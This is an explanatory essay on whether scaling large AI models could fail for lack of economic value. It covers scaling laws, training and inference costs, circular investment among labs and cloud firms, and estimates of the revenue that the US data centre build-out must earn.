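# Could Large AI Models Fail for Lack of Economic Value, and Would Research Go On Without Them?

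## The argument and the terms it needs

Over the past decade, developers have improved artificial intelligence mainly by training larger neural networks on more data with more computing power. Lately they have also used more computing power each time a network answers a question. This approach, called the scaling paradigm, produced ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also set off a wave of building, estimated at $10 trillion between 2025 and 2032 in a Brookings Institution paper cited in The Week's *The AI bubble*. Doubts about whether the building can pay for itself grew when AI shares fell heavily in November 2026.

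One forecast is that companies will stop scaling AI models because the returns will not cover the costs, and that science and technology, including AI research, will continue anyway. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, has made both points together, saying that the industry's business model has heavy upfront costs and unproven profits, and that there are "many different ways of building AI". The forecast has five premises.

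1. Improving AI by scale is expensive, and each step up costs more than the one before.
2. The people who pay will keep paying only if they expect to recover the money from the value that AI produces.
3. That value, or the part of it that sellers manage to collect, may be too small.
4. If it is, investors and companies cut their spending, and the progress that depended on spending slows.
5. Research continues by other routes.

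The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, comes close to asserting the first four. It says that companies are investing ever more for the same rate of improvement, with uncertain returns. If revenue does not arrive, they may cut back sharply, and progress would then depend more on better algorithms. The report presents this as one possible bottleneck, not as a prediction.

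The claim that research continues does not follow from the earlier claims in the list, so it needs its own evidence. Somebody will be doing AI research in 2035 whatever happens to Nvidia's share price, so the claim is only worth arguing about if it means that research continues at a pace people outside the field would notice.

### Training, inference and compute

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight or parameter. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

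Training sets the weights. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the result with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. Inference is running the finished model to answer someone's question. Compute is the amount of computation that training or inference takes. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date.

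A company pays for training before it makes its first sale, and the amount is the same whether ten people use the model or a billion. It pays for inference every time the model answers. So it can earn a margin on each answer and still lose money every year, because it is already paying to train the next model. If the company goes bankrupt, the weights still exist, and whoever takes them over pays only for inference. Newer "reasoning" models make each answer more expensive because they write out intermediate steps first. And according to Bengio and colleagues, most of AI companies' compute spending goes to research and development, which falls into neither category.

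Developers expect bigger models to be better because of scaling laws, which are regularities in past results. Across six orders of magnitude of model size, a tenfold increase in training compute has tended to bring a predictable gain in technical scores. Scaling laws don't predict what customers will pay, and OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvement was in line with the laws. The case that large models could fail for lack of economic value would be much weaker without this gap between scores and sales.

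Progress also comes from gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. These gains matter to the forecast because they let people make progress on small budgets but also let a rival match last year's frontier model cheaply.

### Who pays whom

A firm whose programmers use Claude pays Anthropic either a subscription for each user or a price per million tokens (a token is a chunk of text, roughly a word). Anthropic is an AI lab, a company that trains frontier models. A lab's largest costs are talented staff and compute, and several labs rent their compute because they own no large data centres, as Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*.

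The landlord is usually a hyperscaler, a very large owner of data centres such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet or Oracle. (Meta builds on the same scale, but mostly for its own products.) The landlord charges by the chip-hour or under a negotiated contract with a minimum spend. Sometimes the landlord is a neocloud, a smaller company such as CoreWeave that rents out AI computing capacity, often on borrowed money. The landlord buys chips, about 80% of which are designed by Nvidia, according to The Week, and made by TSMC of Taiwan. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure. Besides chips, it covers data centres, power infrastructure, cooling systems and network equipment (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026, *Financing the AI Buildout*).

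Customers' payments do not yet cover all this, so investors and lenders supply the difference. The hyperscalers used to fund construction from their own operating cash, but Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, in *Financing the AI boom* (2026), expect the size of the investment to push firms towards debt, and private credit (loans from funds instead of banks) to play a fast-growing role.

Many of the investors are also suppliers. The German broadcaster DW, in *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026), traces the pattern to Microsoft, which put $10 billion into OpenAI and gained it as a key cloud customer. Amazon and Alphabet invested in Anthropic, which buys cloud services and chips from them. Nvidia invests in labs and neoclouds that buy its chips, and rents computing capacity back from some of the neoclouds. Its equity investments stood at $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year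 earlier, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia now holds $99bn in shares*.

In circular financing, the same dollar can show up as an investment in a lab, then as a cloud company's revenue, then as a chipmaker's revenue, before any outside customer has spent anything. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a technology strategist at the bank ING, told DW that the deals make strategic sense and are not financial engineering. He may well be right, but the deals still make it hard to tell from sales figures how much outside customers are spending. Anthropic gets almost half of its revenue from Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Some of that revenue indirectly reflects demand from outside customers, since Microsoft uses Anthropic's models in the Copilot products it sells.

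Vertical integration also makes AI revenue harder to measure. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, divide the industry into five layers (computing hardware, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications) and find that each of the American giants now sells in three or four of them, up from two in the early 2000s. A company like Alphabet is partly its own customer, and the hyperscalers do not publish a formal split between AI and ordinary cloud revenue.

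Much of the public evidence about the labs comes as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A lab that sells $1 billion of services in December has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it booked only $6 billion over the year. The figure to compare it with is required revenue, the yearly sales that would give investors a stated return on what they built.

### Three meanings of "fail"

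"Scaling will fail" can mean that investors lose money, that spending on larger models stops growing, or that people abandon the technology. Writers on the subject often switch between these meanings, and so draw conclusions their arguments don't support.

Investors can lose the money they have already spent on AI while the models remain useful. Suppose a neocloud borrows too much, goes bankrupt, and its creditors sell the data centre for a third of what it cost. The new owner can run the same models on the same chips, rent them out at the same prices, and make a profit. Fortune (2026) reports that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, groups AI with the canals of the 1830s, the British railways of the 1840s and the dot-com companies. All of them rested on a real breakthrough, and all drew more capital than the returns could justify. Max Woolf,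 quoted in Willison (2025), argued that language models can be both a bad investment and useful, and that the collapse of OpenAI would not end them.

Spending can keep growing despite losses if firms expect the next dollar to earn enough and still have money to invest. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models the boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. Each firm counts sales taken from a rival as a gain, although for society those sales only move from one firm to another. Firms therefore overspend, reaching about 1.5 times the efficient level in the paper's main calibration. They can continue this for a while, but in the same model, heavy early commitment and debt make a bust more likely, and a larger boom makes the bust deeper. Conversely, a shortage of electricity could cap the size of new models even while investors in existing ones do very well.

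A technology can stop growing without being abandoned. Bengio and colleagues take the example of passenger aircraft from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Aircraft speed rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, but airlines kept flying. The nearest thing to abandonment in AI is an AI winter, a period of sharply reduced funding and interest in research, and even then some of the technology can remain in use. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, describes the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied hand-written rules drawn from human specialists. Investors and funders abandoned them, but rule processing later became an ordinary feature of database software.

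A crash in AI shares shows that investors have lost money. Concluding that labs will stop building larger models requires a further claim about next year's funding, and concluding that the technology is finished requires a reason why its users would stop using it.

### Social value, captured value and profit

Suppose a programmer pays $20 a month for an AI assistant that saves her $300 worth of work and costs the lab $25 to provide. Social value is everyone's benefits minus everyone's costs, whether or not money changes hands. Here it is $300 minus $25, or $275. Captured value is the part that reaches the seller as revenue, here $20. Profit is revenue minus the seller's own costs, so the lab loses $5 a month even though the assistant creates $275 of social value.

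| | Sellers' revenue exceeds their costs | Sellers' revenue falls short of their costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits to everyone exceed costs to everyone** | A busy bakery | A bus line that loses money on fares but saves the whole town time |
| **Benefits to everyone fall short of costs to everyone** | A factory that sells at a profit and poisons the river downstream | A restaurant nobody likes, which closes within a year |

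The economist Paul Krugman suspects that AI is like the bus line. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, he calls it a remarkable technology that may yield large payoffs, but doubts that the companies building it can capture enough of them. Biotechnology is an earlier example. Public biotech companies had cumulative net losses of more than $40 billion by 2004, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by Fortune (2025), yet the boom of the 1990s led to life-saving drugs.

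Scaling fails as a business in either cell on the right, but the two cells have different consequences for research. If AI is a bus line, then governments, universities and foundations have a reason to pay for what investors will not. If AI is the bad restaurant, the money ought to go elsewhere, and a crash would free engineers and electricity for better uses. The table also treats all spending on AI as a single case, when the first trillion dollars could easily have belonged with the bakery and the latest trillion with the restaurant.

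### Why the cause matters

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini lists several things that could stop language models from improving: training data or funding may run out, compute may be short, or the underlying design may have a hard limit. These would all look similar on a chart of progress, but they would leave researchers in very different positions.

A technical limit means that more compute no longer produces better models. More spending cannot then make scaling work, and people with different ideas have the best claim on whatever funding is left. They may not get it, because funders who have just lost large sums on AI may not bother to distinguish one kind of AI from another.

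Failure through price competition is much better for science. The models work, but rivals and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, drive the price down towards the cost of inference. Labs then cannot recover the cost of the next training run, but scientists get capable tools at very low prices.

High interest rates hurt anyone who needs money now for results later. A dollar due in ten years is worth about 61 cents today at 5% interest and about 39 cents at 10%. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, told DW that this makes interest rates a bigger danger to AI companies than circular deals. Start-ups pursuing alternatives to scaling are at least as exposed, because some have raised over $1 billion without a product. But interest rates eventually fall again, and scaling could then resume where it stopped.

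### Who believes what

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, calls AI an "industrial bubble" that will leave society better off when it ends. According to The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*, the investor Ruchir Sharma expects severe but temporary damage and thinks AI will move forward as the frenzy fades. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital thinks only artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches or surpasses human cognition, could justify the planned spending.

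Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, denies that scaling language models will be enough to reach human-level AI, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever thinks the field is back in an age of research. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, considers a stall possible but unlikely, as Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*.

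Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* disagrees most sharply with the forecast as a whole. It argues that language models still seem to get better results with scale, and that if somebody invents a better method, any frontier lab willing to bet on it could quickly give it enormous amounts of compute. The other routes would then use the same data centres.

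## Why each further gain from scale costs more

A language model writes by predicting the next token. Developers measure its predictions with a score called the loss, which is lower when the model gave more probability to the token that actually came next. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as compute rises. The fall slows as compute rises, so each further improvement of the same size costs more than the last.

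### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the results. If a developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more training, the loss follows

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next cut of 11% takes ten times as much compute again. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, which is about a million.

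Kaplan and colleagues knew that the formula had to fail eventually, because it sends the loss towards zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. (Several words could follow "For breakfast she had".) Later formulas therefore include a floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the floor, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text.

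The new law also changed the advice on how to use additional compute. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of it into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model and data should grow at about the same rate. They calculated that the compute used for an earlier model, Gopher, would have been better used to train a model a quarter of the size on four times as much text. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier mistake to extrapolation from the early part of training runs, which made large, briefly trained models look better than they were.

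The worked example depends heavily on the floor. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate this result for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. They found that the published numbers fitted the data poorly, so they refitted the formula. In their version, the part of the loss above the floor falls as roughly the 0.18 power of compute if model and data grow in the right proportion. Halving that part takes about 50 times the compute, or about 90 times with the original numbers.

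| Increase in training compute | Cut in total loss (Kaplan and colleagues) | Cut in loss above the floor (Besiroglu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% | 34% |
| 100 times | 21% | 56% |
| 1,000 times | 29% | 71% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 91% |

The percentages in the second column look far better in large part because of what they measure. By the refitted formula, Chinchilla has a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor. Fifty times the compute would halve the remaining 0.16 and bring the total to about 1.90. That reduces the loss above the floor by 50% and the total loss by 4%.

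A small percentage change in loss can therefore represent a large amount of compute. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that repeating some of the training data raised the loss by only 2 to 4% in its experiments. The share of compute wasted was much larger, because a run without repetition would have needed less compute to reach the same loss.

These formulas all summarize past experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls the power law a local empirical model and says its slope differs between experimental settings. The floor, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at 1.69, is also uncertain. In the tests reported in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse the further they extrapolated beyond the compute used to fit it. A lab planning a $10 billion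 run therefore can't be sure what loss it will get. But the formulas all have the same shape: each equal percentage cut in the reducible loss requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so each cut takes a larger increase in compute than the last.

### Ord's case against the bargain

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calls these laws proof of poor scaling. He grants that they are smooth and have held for a long time, but thinks people have been impressed by the wrong feature. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With an exponent of 0.05, the compute required then rises as the 20th power of accuracy. The data required rises as the 11th power and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow that steeply.

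The published charts make this hard to see, because the compute axis covers many orders of magnitude and the loss axis covers about half of one. Ord also notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times the compute of GPT-3. People noticed the improvement each time, but in most areas of life they would expect 70 times the effort to make a noticeable difference. He told 80,000 Hours that the industry had halved the error once by using a million times the compute, that a second halving would take another millionfold increase, and that by the third halving "probably it's game over".

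This is a good argument against anyone who takes a straight line on a scaling chart to mean that progress will be cheap. It's weaker as a measure of how poor the returns from scale are. Ord considers the Chinchilla results even worse news, because the curve bends away from a straight line and so improves more slowly than a power law. But a floor on the loss produces the same kind of bend. If that floor is randomness in language that no model could remove, what matters is the loss above it, which falls faster than the 2020 law suggests.

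The loss is also a logarithm, so a loss of 6 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 400. At a loss of 3, the probability is about 1 in 20. Ord describes that change as halving the error, but it is equally a twentyfold increase in the probability given to the correct token, and customers don't pay for either quantity.

### What a training run costs

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the compute for a frontier training run cost about $500 million, and reported projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that it could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data, so money may run short first.

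Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (2024) that each further gain from scale will cost more. He compares the first transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which cost around $1,000 to train in 2017, with Google's Gemini Ultra, which cost $120 million in 2023. The price of a computation halved about every two years, but the number of computations grew much faster than the price fell. Cheaper electricity would not have helped much, because it made up only 4 to 6% of the cost of training, far less than staff and specialised chips.

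In *The tension between AI and productivity*, Martens projects that if training costs keep growing by a factor of 2.4 to 2.6 a year, training a single model would cost $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. The hardware costs about ten times as much as a training run, though a firm can use it for several models. Assuming that at least five large firms each build their own, he estimates total investment at $2.5 trillion in 2030 and $250 trillion in 2035. The 2035 figure is about 160% of the world output he expects that year. He concludes that the current pace would become "totally unaffordable within a decade".

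Martens describes the $2.5 trillion figure for 2030 as 7% of world GDP, but it is less than 2% of the $143 trillion GDP he projects. It is 7% of world investment, which would still be an extraordinary share for one technology but is much easier to imagine paying than 7% of GDP. The projected spending becomes impossible because it compounds for another five years after 2030.

So far, costs have kept up with his extrapolation. He put the cost of training a top model at nearly $200 million in late 2024. A little over a year later, Bengio and colleagues put it at $500 million, 2.5 times as much. The comparison is rough because his figure includes staff and theirs covers only compute. Spending by individual labs has risen even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according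 to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026).

Martens's arithmetic shows that the growth rate must fall before 2035, but scaling need not have failed by then. A firm that can't afford a $60 billion model can train a $20 billion one and still have the largest model it has ever built. Martens also estimates that productivity growth of 3% a year across the advanced economies would sustain the trend to 2030. That rate is demanding, though he doesn't call it impossible. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *The Incongruent Economics of AI*, he expected investment costs to be a chokepoint even in the most optimistic scenarios, and said that developers were already shifting work away from upfront investment.

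### The second bill

Much of that work has moved to inference. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two, according to a standard estimate that Kaplan and colleagues also use. Inference has therefore used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on.

Chinchilla, which trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, would reach that point after generating 4.2 trillion. At 500 tokens per answer, that would take 8.4 billion answers. If it first wrote out 10,000 tokens of reasoning each time, it would take only 420 million, which a popular product could reach in days. Reasoning also increases the compute needed for training, because developers have to train models to reason well.

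Labs can trade training costs against the cost of running a model. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model after release. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than that. A larger model trained with the same compute would reach a lower loss, but the small one is cheaper to run for every answer.

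In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord tries to estimate how the second bill grows, using data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps without help. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Over the seven years that METR's series covers, the leading models' parameter counts grew about 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold.

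Ord divides the cost of a model doing a task by the hours a human would need, then compares this hourly rate with a software engineer's $120. Each model has a task length at which its hourly rate is lowest, and this minimum was 40 cents for xAI's Grok 4 and $40 for OpenAI's o3. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks in its range, where it failed half the time. If a customer can recognise the failures and try again, each hour of successful work at that length costs about $700, excluding the cost of checking it.

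Ord warns against relying on the highest cost figures, because METR estimated the prices for the OpenAI models and may have set them several times too high. The sample is also small, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Prices for a fixed level of capability fall quickly, so a task that costs more with a model than with an engineer one year may cost much less the next. Ord expects the gap between record results and practical use to grow, and compares the record-setting systems to Formula 1 cars.

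### From error to value

Suppose an agent has to complete 100 steps in a row and gets each one right 99% of the time. It will finish the job about 37% of the time. If its error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, it will finish about 90% of the time. A business that had no use for the first agent might pay a great deal for the second, although the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

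Ord has similarly modelled agents as having a constant chance of failure for each minute that a human would need. In that model, halving the failure rate doubles the length of task that an agent can handle, and an agent that succeeds half the time on 70-minute tasks would succeed 99% of the time on one-minute tasks. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord accepts later work by Gus Hamilton showing that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of the task length at which agents reach 99% reliability differ from METR's by a factor of 20, so both are too uncertain to support a business plan.

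The same facts can look bleak when progress is measured by a test score, as in an older projection. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, estimated how often programs written by a model would pass a test at different compute budgets. The cost per percentage point can be calculated from these estimates.

| Compute budget | Programs that pass | Cost of each extra percentage point |
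|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% | – |
| $100 million | 75% | $9 million |
| $1 billion | 80% | $180 million |
| $1 trillion | 90% | $100 billion |

Lohn's projection varied the budget but not the method, and on its numbers nobody would build the trillion-dollar model. But when he published the brief, the best systems had already beaten 90% at far lower cost, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Lohn also allowed that a small gain in performance might make a valuable use possible.

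CSET's accompanying *Summary of Scaling AI* also concluded that demand for the largest models was slowing and that their training compute was growing less steeply. That forecast has aged badly too, because labs have since kept increasing their compute severalfold each year. This shows they were willing to pay for shrinking gains in test scores, though they could all be wrong that the gains are worth the money.

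Measured by METR's time horizons, the usefulness of models has grown far faster than the loss has fallen. The length of software task that agents complete 80% of the time has doubled about every seven months, according to Bengio and colleagues, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, while training compute grew about fivefold a year. If compute alone had caused the improvement, task length would have risen as roughly the 0.7 power of compute, compared with 0.05 for the loss in 2020. Compute did not cause all of it, because algorithms also improved and models generated many more tokens per task.

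The horizons of the newest models became hard to measure in 2026. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The page cautioned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks, too few of which were long.

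A long time horizon is also weaker evidence of economic value than it seems. METR lets each model use compute until its performance levels off, so the headline number doesn't account for cost. Unlike much of a real engineer's work, the tasks don't involve incomplete information or coordination with others. An 80% success rate is also probably too low for many professional uses. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, an agent's code worked, but people still had to do considerable work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

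Even people who have looked for a link between task length and economic value are unclear about what it is. In the discussion thread, Ben West pointed out that if human wages are constant, a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, but he rejected this as too simple. He asked about two OpenAI graphs in which the company's compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. OpenAI presents the growth in compute as a cause of the growth in revenue. Ord doubts this because revenue would have to rise almost exactly in proportion to compute, even as technology, competition and customers changed. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. His doubt seems right to me. The graphs are too simple to support OpenAI's conclusion, but they also can't show that more compute would have earned less.

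There is therefore strong evidence that each further cut in error costs more, but much weaker evidence that each further dollar buys less value. Ord accepts this distinction in *The Scaling Paradox*, writing that financial returns could rise much faster than technical quality, perhaps even faster than spending. That would explain why a few firms each invest as much as they can.

His forecast is also milder than his calculations suggest. He expects labs to keep scaling, with scale contributing perhaps half as much to progress as it has since 2020, and a noticeable slowdown from 2027. Until then, a lab can continue as long as each model earns enough profit to pay for the next training run, or investors believe that a later model will.

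## How much revenue the spending must earn

Most of the money behind larger models goes into data centres, which their owners use for both training and inference. The spending pays off only if the data centres earn enough over their working lives. A short formula gives the yearly sales they need:

required revenue = capital × yearly charge ÷ operating cash margin

Capital is what the builders spent. The yearly charge is the fraction of capital they must recover each year to replace what wears out and pay investors a return. The operating cash margin is the share of sales left after running costs such as electricity and staff. If a landlord spends $100 on a building, needs $12 a year from it and keeps half the rent after running costs, the rent must be $24 a year.

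### The charge on chips and buildings

The charge depends heavily on how long the assets last. If investors want a return of r a year on something that lasts n years, and it earns the same amount every year, then

charge = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Banks set mortgage payments the same way. At a 10% return, equipment that lasts six years has to earn 23% of its price each year, while a building that lasts 20 years has to earn only 12%.

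Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of finance and real estate at Columbia Business School, estimates that a 200-megawatt data centre campus costs $8.2 billion. The computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, the building $2.2 billion and the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion. He assumes the equipment lasts six years. If the building and power infrastructure last 20, the equipment has to earn $1.29 billion a year and everything else $0.31 billion. The total of $1.59 billion is 19.4% of the capital, so with a 50% margin the campus needs sales of $3.2 billion a year.

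| Case for one 200-megawatt campus | Cash needed each year | Sales needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% return, six-year equipment, 50% margin | $1.59 billion | $3.2 billion |
| The same, but equipment lasts three years | $2.56 billion | $5.1 billion |
| The same, but the margin is one-third | $1.59 billion | $4.8 billion |
| The same, but investors accept 5% | $1.31 billion | $2.6 billion |
| The same, but investors only want their money back | $1.06 billion | $2.1 billion |

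Halving the life of the equipment raises the required sales by about 60%, while halving the return investors require lowers them by less than 20%. Even investors who wanted no profit would need two-thirds of the original sales, because most of the charge pays for replacing computers. Patient investors would therefore help less than they would with a railway or a dam.

### From one campus to the whole build-out

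Van Nieuwerburgh's September 2026 paper for the Brookings Institution projects that American builders will complete 183 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032. The country now has about 57 gigawatts installed, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. Van Nieuwerburgh expects builders to spend $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, including work on projects that open after 2032.

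EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) reports that the September version of his model put required revenue at $3.725 trillion a year. With a 50% margin, that leaves $1.86 trillion a year in cash. At the campus's charge of 19.4%, this would pay for about $9.6 trillion of capital. That is a little below $10.3 trillion, presumably because some of the spending goes into campuses that will earn nothing until after 2032. Both figures are well above the $7.5 trillion that 183 gigawatts would cost at his current price of $41 billion per gigawatt, so the total seems to allow for rising costs.

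Sales of $3.7 trillion would equal about 9% of American GDP in 2032 if the economy grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. Some of those sales would come from abroad, since customers in other countries can use American data centres. CNA reports that Van Nieuwerburgh compares the target with the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is roughly $100 billion a year. That revenue would have to grow by about 80% a year to reach $3.7 trillion by 2032.

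That growth rate is higher than the model requires. The campuses need the $3.7 trillion only once they are fully running, and those that open in 2032 will take time to fill. If the industry had until 2035, growth of about 50% a year would be enough. Other companies also sell AI, so the two labs would not have to earn all of the revenue themselves.

In October, Van Nieuwerburgh updated the model to nearly $9 trillion of investment, 188 gigawatts and $3.55 trillion of required revenue. In two of his sensitivity cases, reported by EconoTimes, required revenue rises to $5.38 trillion if the operating margin is one-third, and to $5.7 trillion if the computing equipment lasts three years instead of six. The second increase is about 60%, the same as for the single campus.

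### How long a chip earns its keep

Required sales would be more than $2 trillion a year higher if AI chips last three years instead of six, and analysts disagree about which is closer to the truth. Technology companies generally spread the cost of their AI chips over five or six years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that the real life is much shorter, partly because heat and electrical stress wear the chips out. Newer chips also make old ones uncompetitive. Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as its H100, so a three-year-old chip can be obsolete even if it still works.

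CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, gave contrary evidence in remarks to investors quoted by MBI Deep Dives. It said it had signed a contract running into 2029 for A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, at a price it called attractive, and that its older chips were largely sold out.

CoreWeave benefits from long chip lifetimes because it owns many ageing chips. Still, a customer did sign the contract, so at least some chips can be rented out for nine years. It is less clear whether they earn back their cost. The formula assumes that a chip earns as much in its sixth year as in its first, which is false if its rental price has fallen to a fraction of the original by then.

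The contract also dates from a shortage. An old chip is worth running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of its electricity and upkeep, and rents are high when customers can't get anything newer. Van Nieuwerburgh, quoted in EconoTimes, warns that prices after the capacity now under construction opens can't be predicted from today's shortage. If builders carry out their plans, they will add so many better chips that the ones they already own will have shorter useful lives, whereas cutting back would make the old chips last longer. The three-year case therefore applies mainly if the boom continues, which is also when the most capital is at stake.

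### Bigger than the railways, with a qualification

Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion averages 3.63% of American GDP a year. The table sets this beside his figures for earlier build-outs.

| Build-out | Period | Average yearly share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.63% |
| Railways | 1870–1890 | 2.24% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | From the 1950s | Just over 1% |
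| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 1.10% |

The figure for electrification comes from Van Nieuwerburgh's draft of March 2026, which gave different figures for the others: 2.4% for railways, 1.6% for highways, 0.8% for telecoms and 2.8% for AI. AI had the highest figure in both versions, but the gap between highways and telecoms almost vanished in the six months between them. He has since said that he assembled the historical figures on different bases, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). He also thinks the railway figure may be too low, because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock.

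That omission matters a good deal because chips are AI's equivalent of rolling stock. Computing equipment, most of it chips, makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a campus. Without it, AI's share falls from 3.63% to about 1.2% of GDP a year, which is roughly half the railway figure and close to the one for telecoms. The 3.63% figure is the right one for working out how much the industry must earn, but 1.2% is a better guide to how much of the build-out will still be standing in 20 years.

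*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total rose from 0.6% of American GDP in 2022 to 1.2% in 2025. Company forecasts imply 2.4% for 2026, which would exceed the telecoms boom's peak of about 1.5%. The comparison is approximate because the companies' totals include warehouses and sites in other countries.

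### Other estimates of the bill

The economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, writing on Bernstein's Substack, econjared, reach a similar conclusion by a more detailed method. For Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, they estimate each company's yearly spending on AI and assign 60% to equipment, which lasts five or six years, and 40% to buildings, which last 39. They then use a discounted cash flow model, which counts a dollar received later as worth less than a dollar today, to calculate the sales that would justify the spending after tax.

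The model has three cases. In the low case, the companies need only cover their cost of capital, which is what they have to pay lenders and shareholders, and the estimate of the AI revenue they have already earned is generous. The baseline uses the return companies usually demand of a new project, often three or four percentage points above the cost of capital. In the high case, AI has to be as profitable as the companies' existing businesses, and only AI revenue they have explicitly disclosed counts.

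Bernstein and Cummings estimate that the six companies have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it. To justify that spending, the companies would need to earn another $2.4 trillion to $3.8 trillion over the next six years. The campus formula above gives $2.8 trillion for the same capital, which is within that range. If the companies also spend the $5.7 trillion that analysts forecast for 2026 to 2030, they would need to earn $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion over ten years. Bernstein and Cummings note that the lower figure is about as much as these companies earned from all their businesses in the past ten years.

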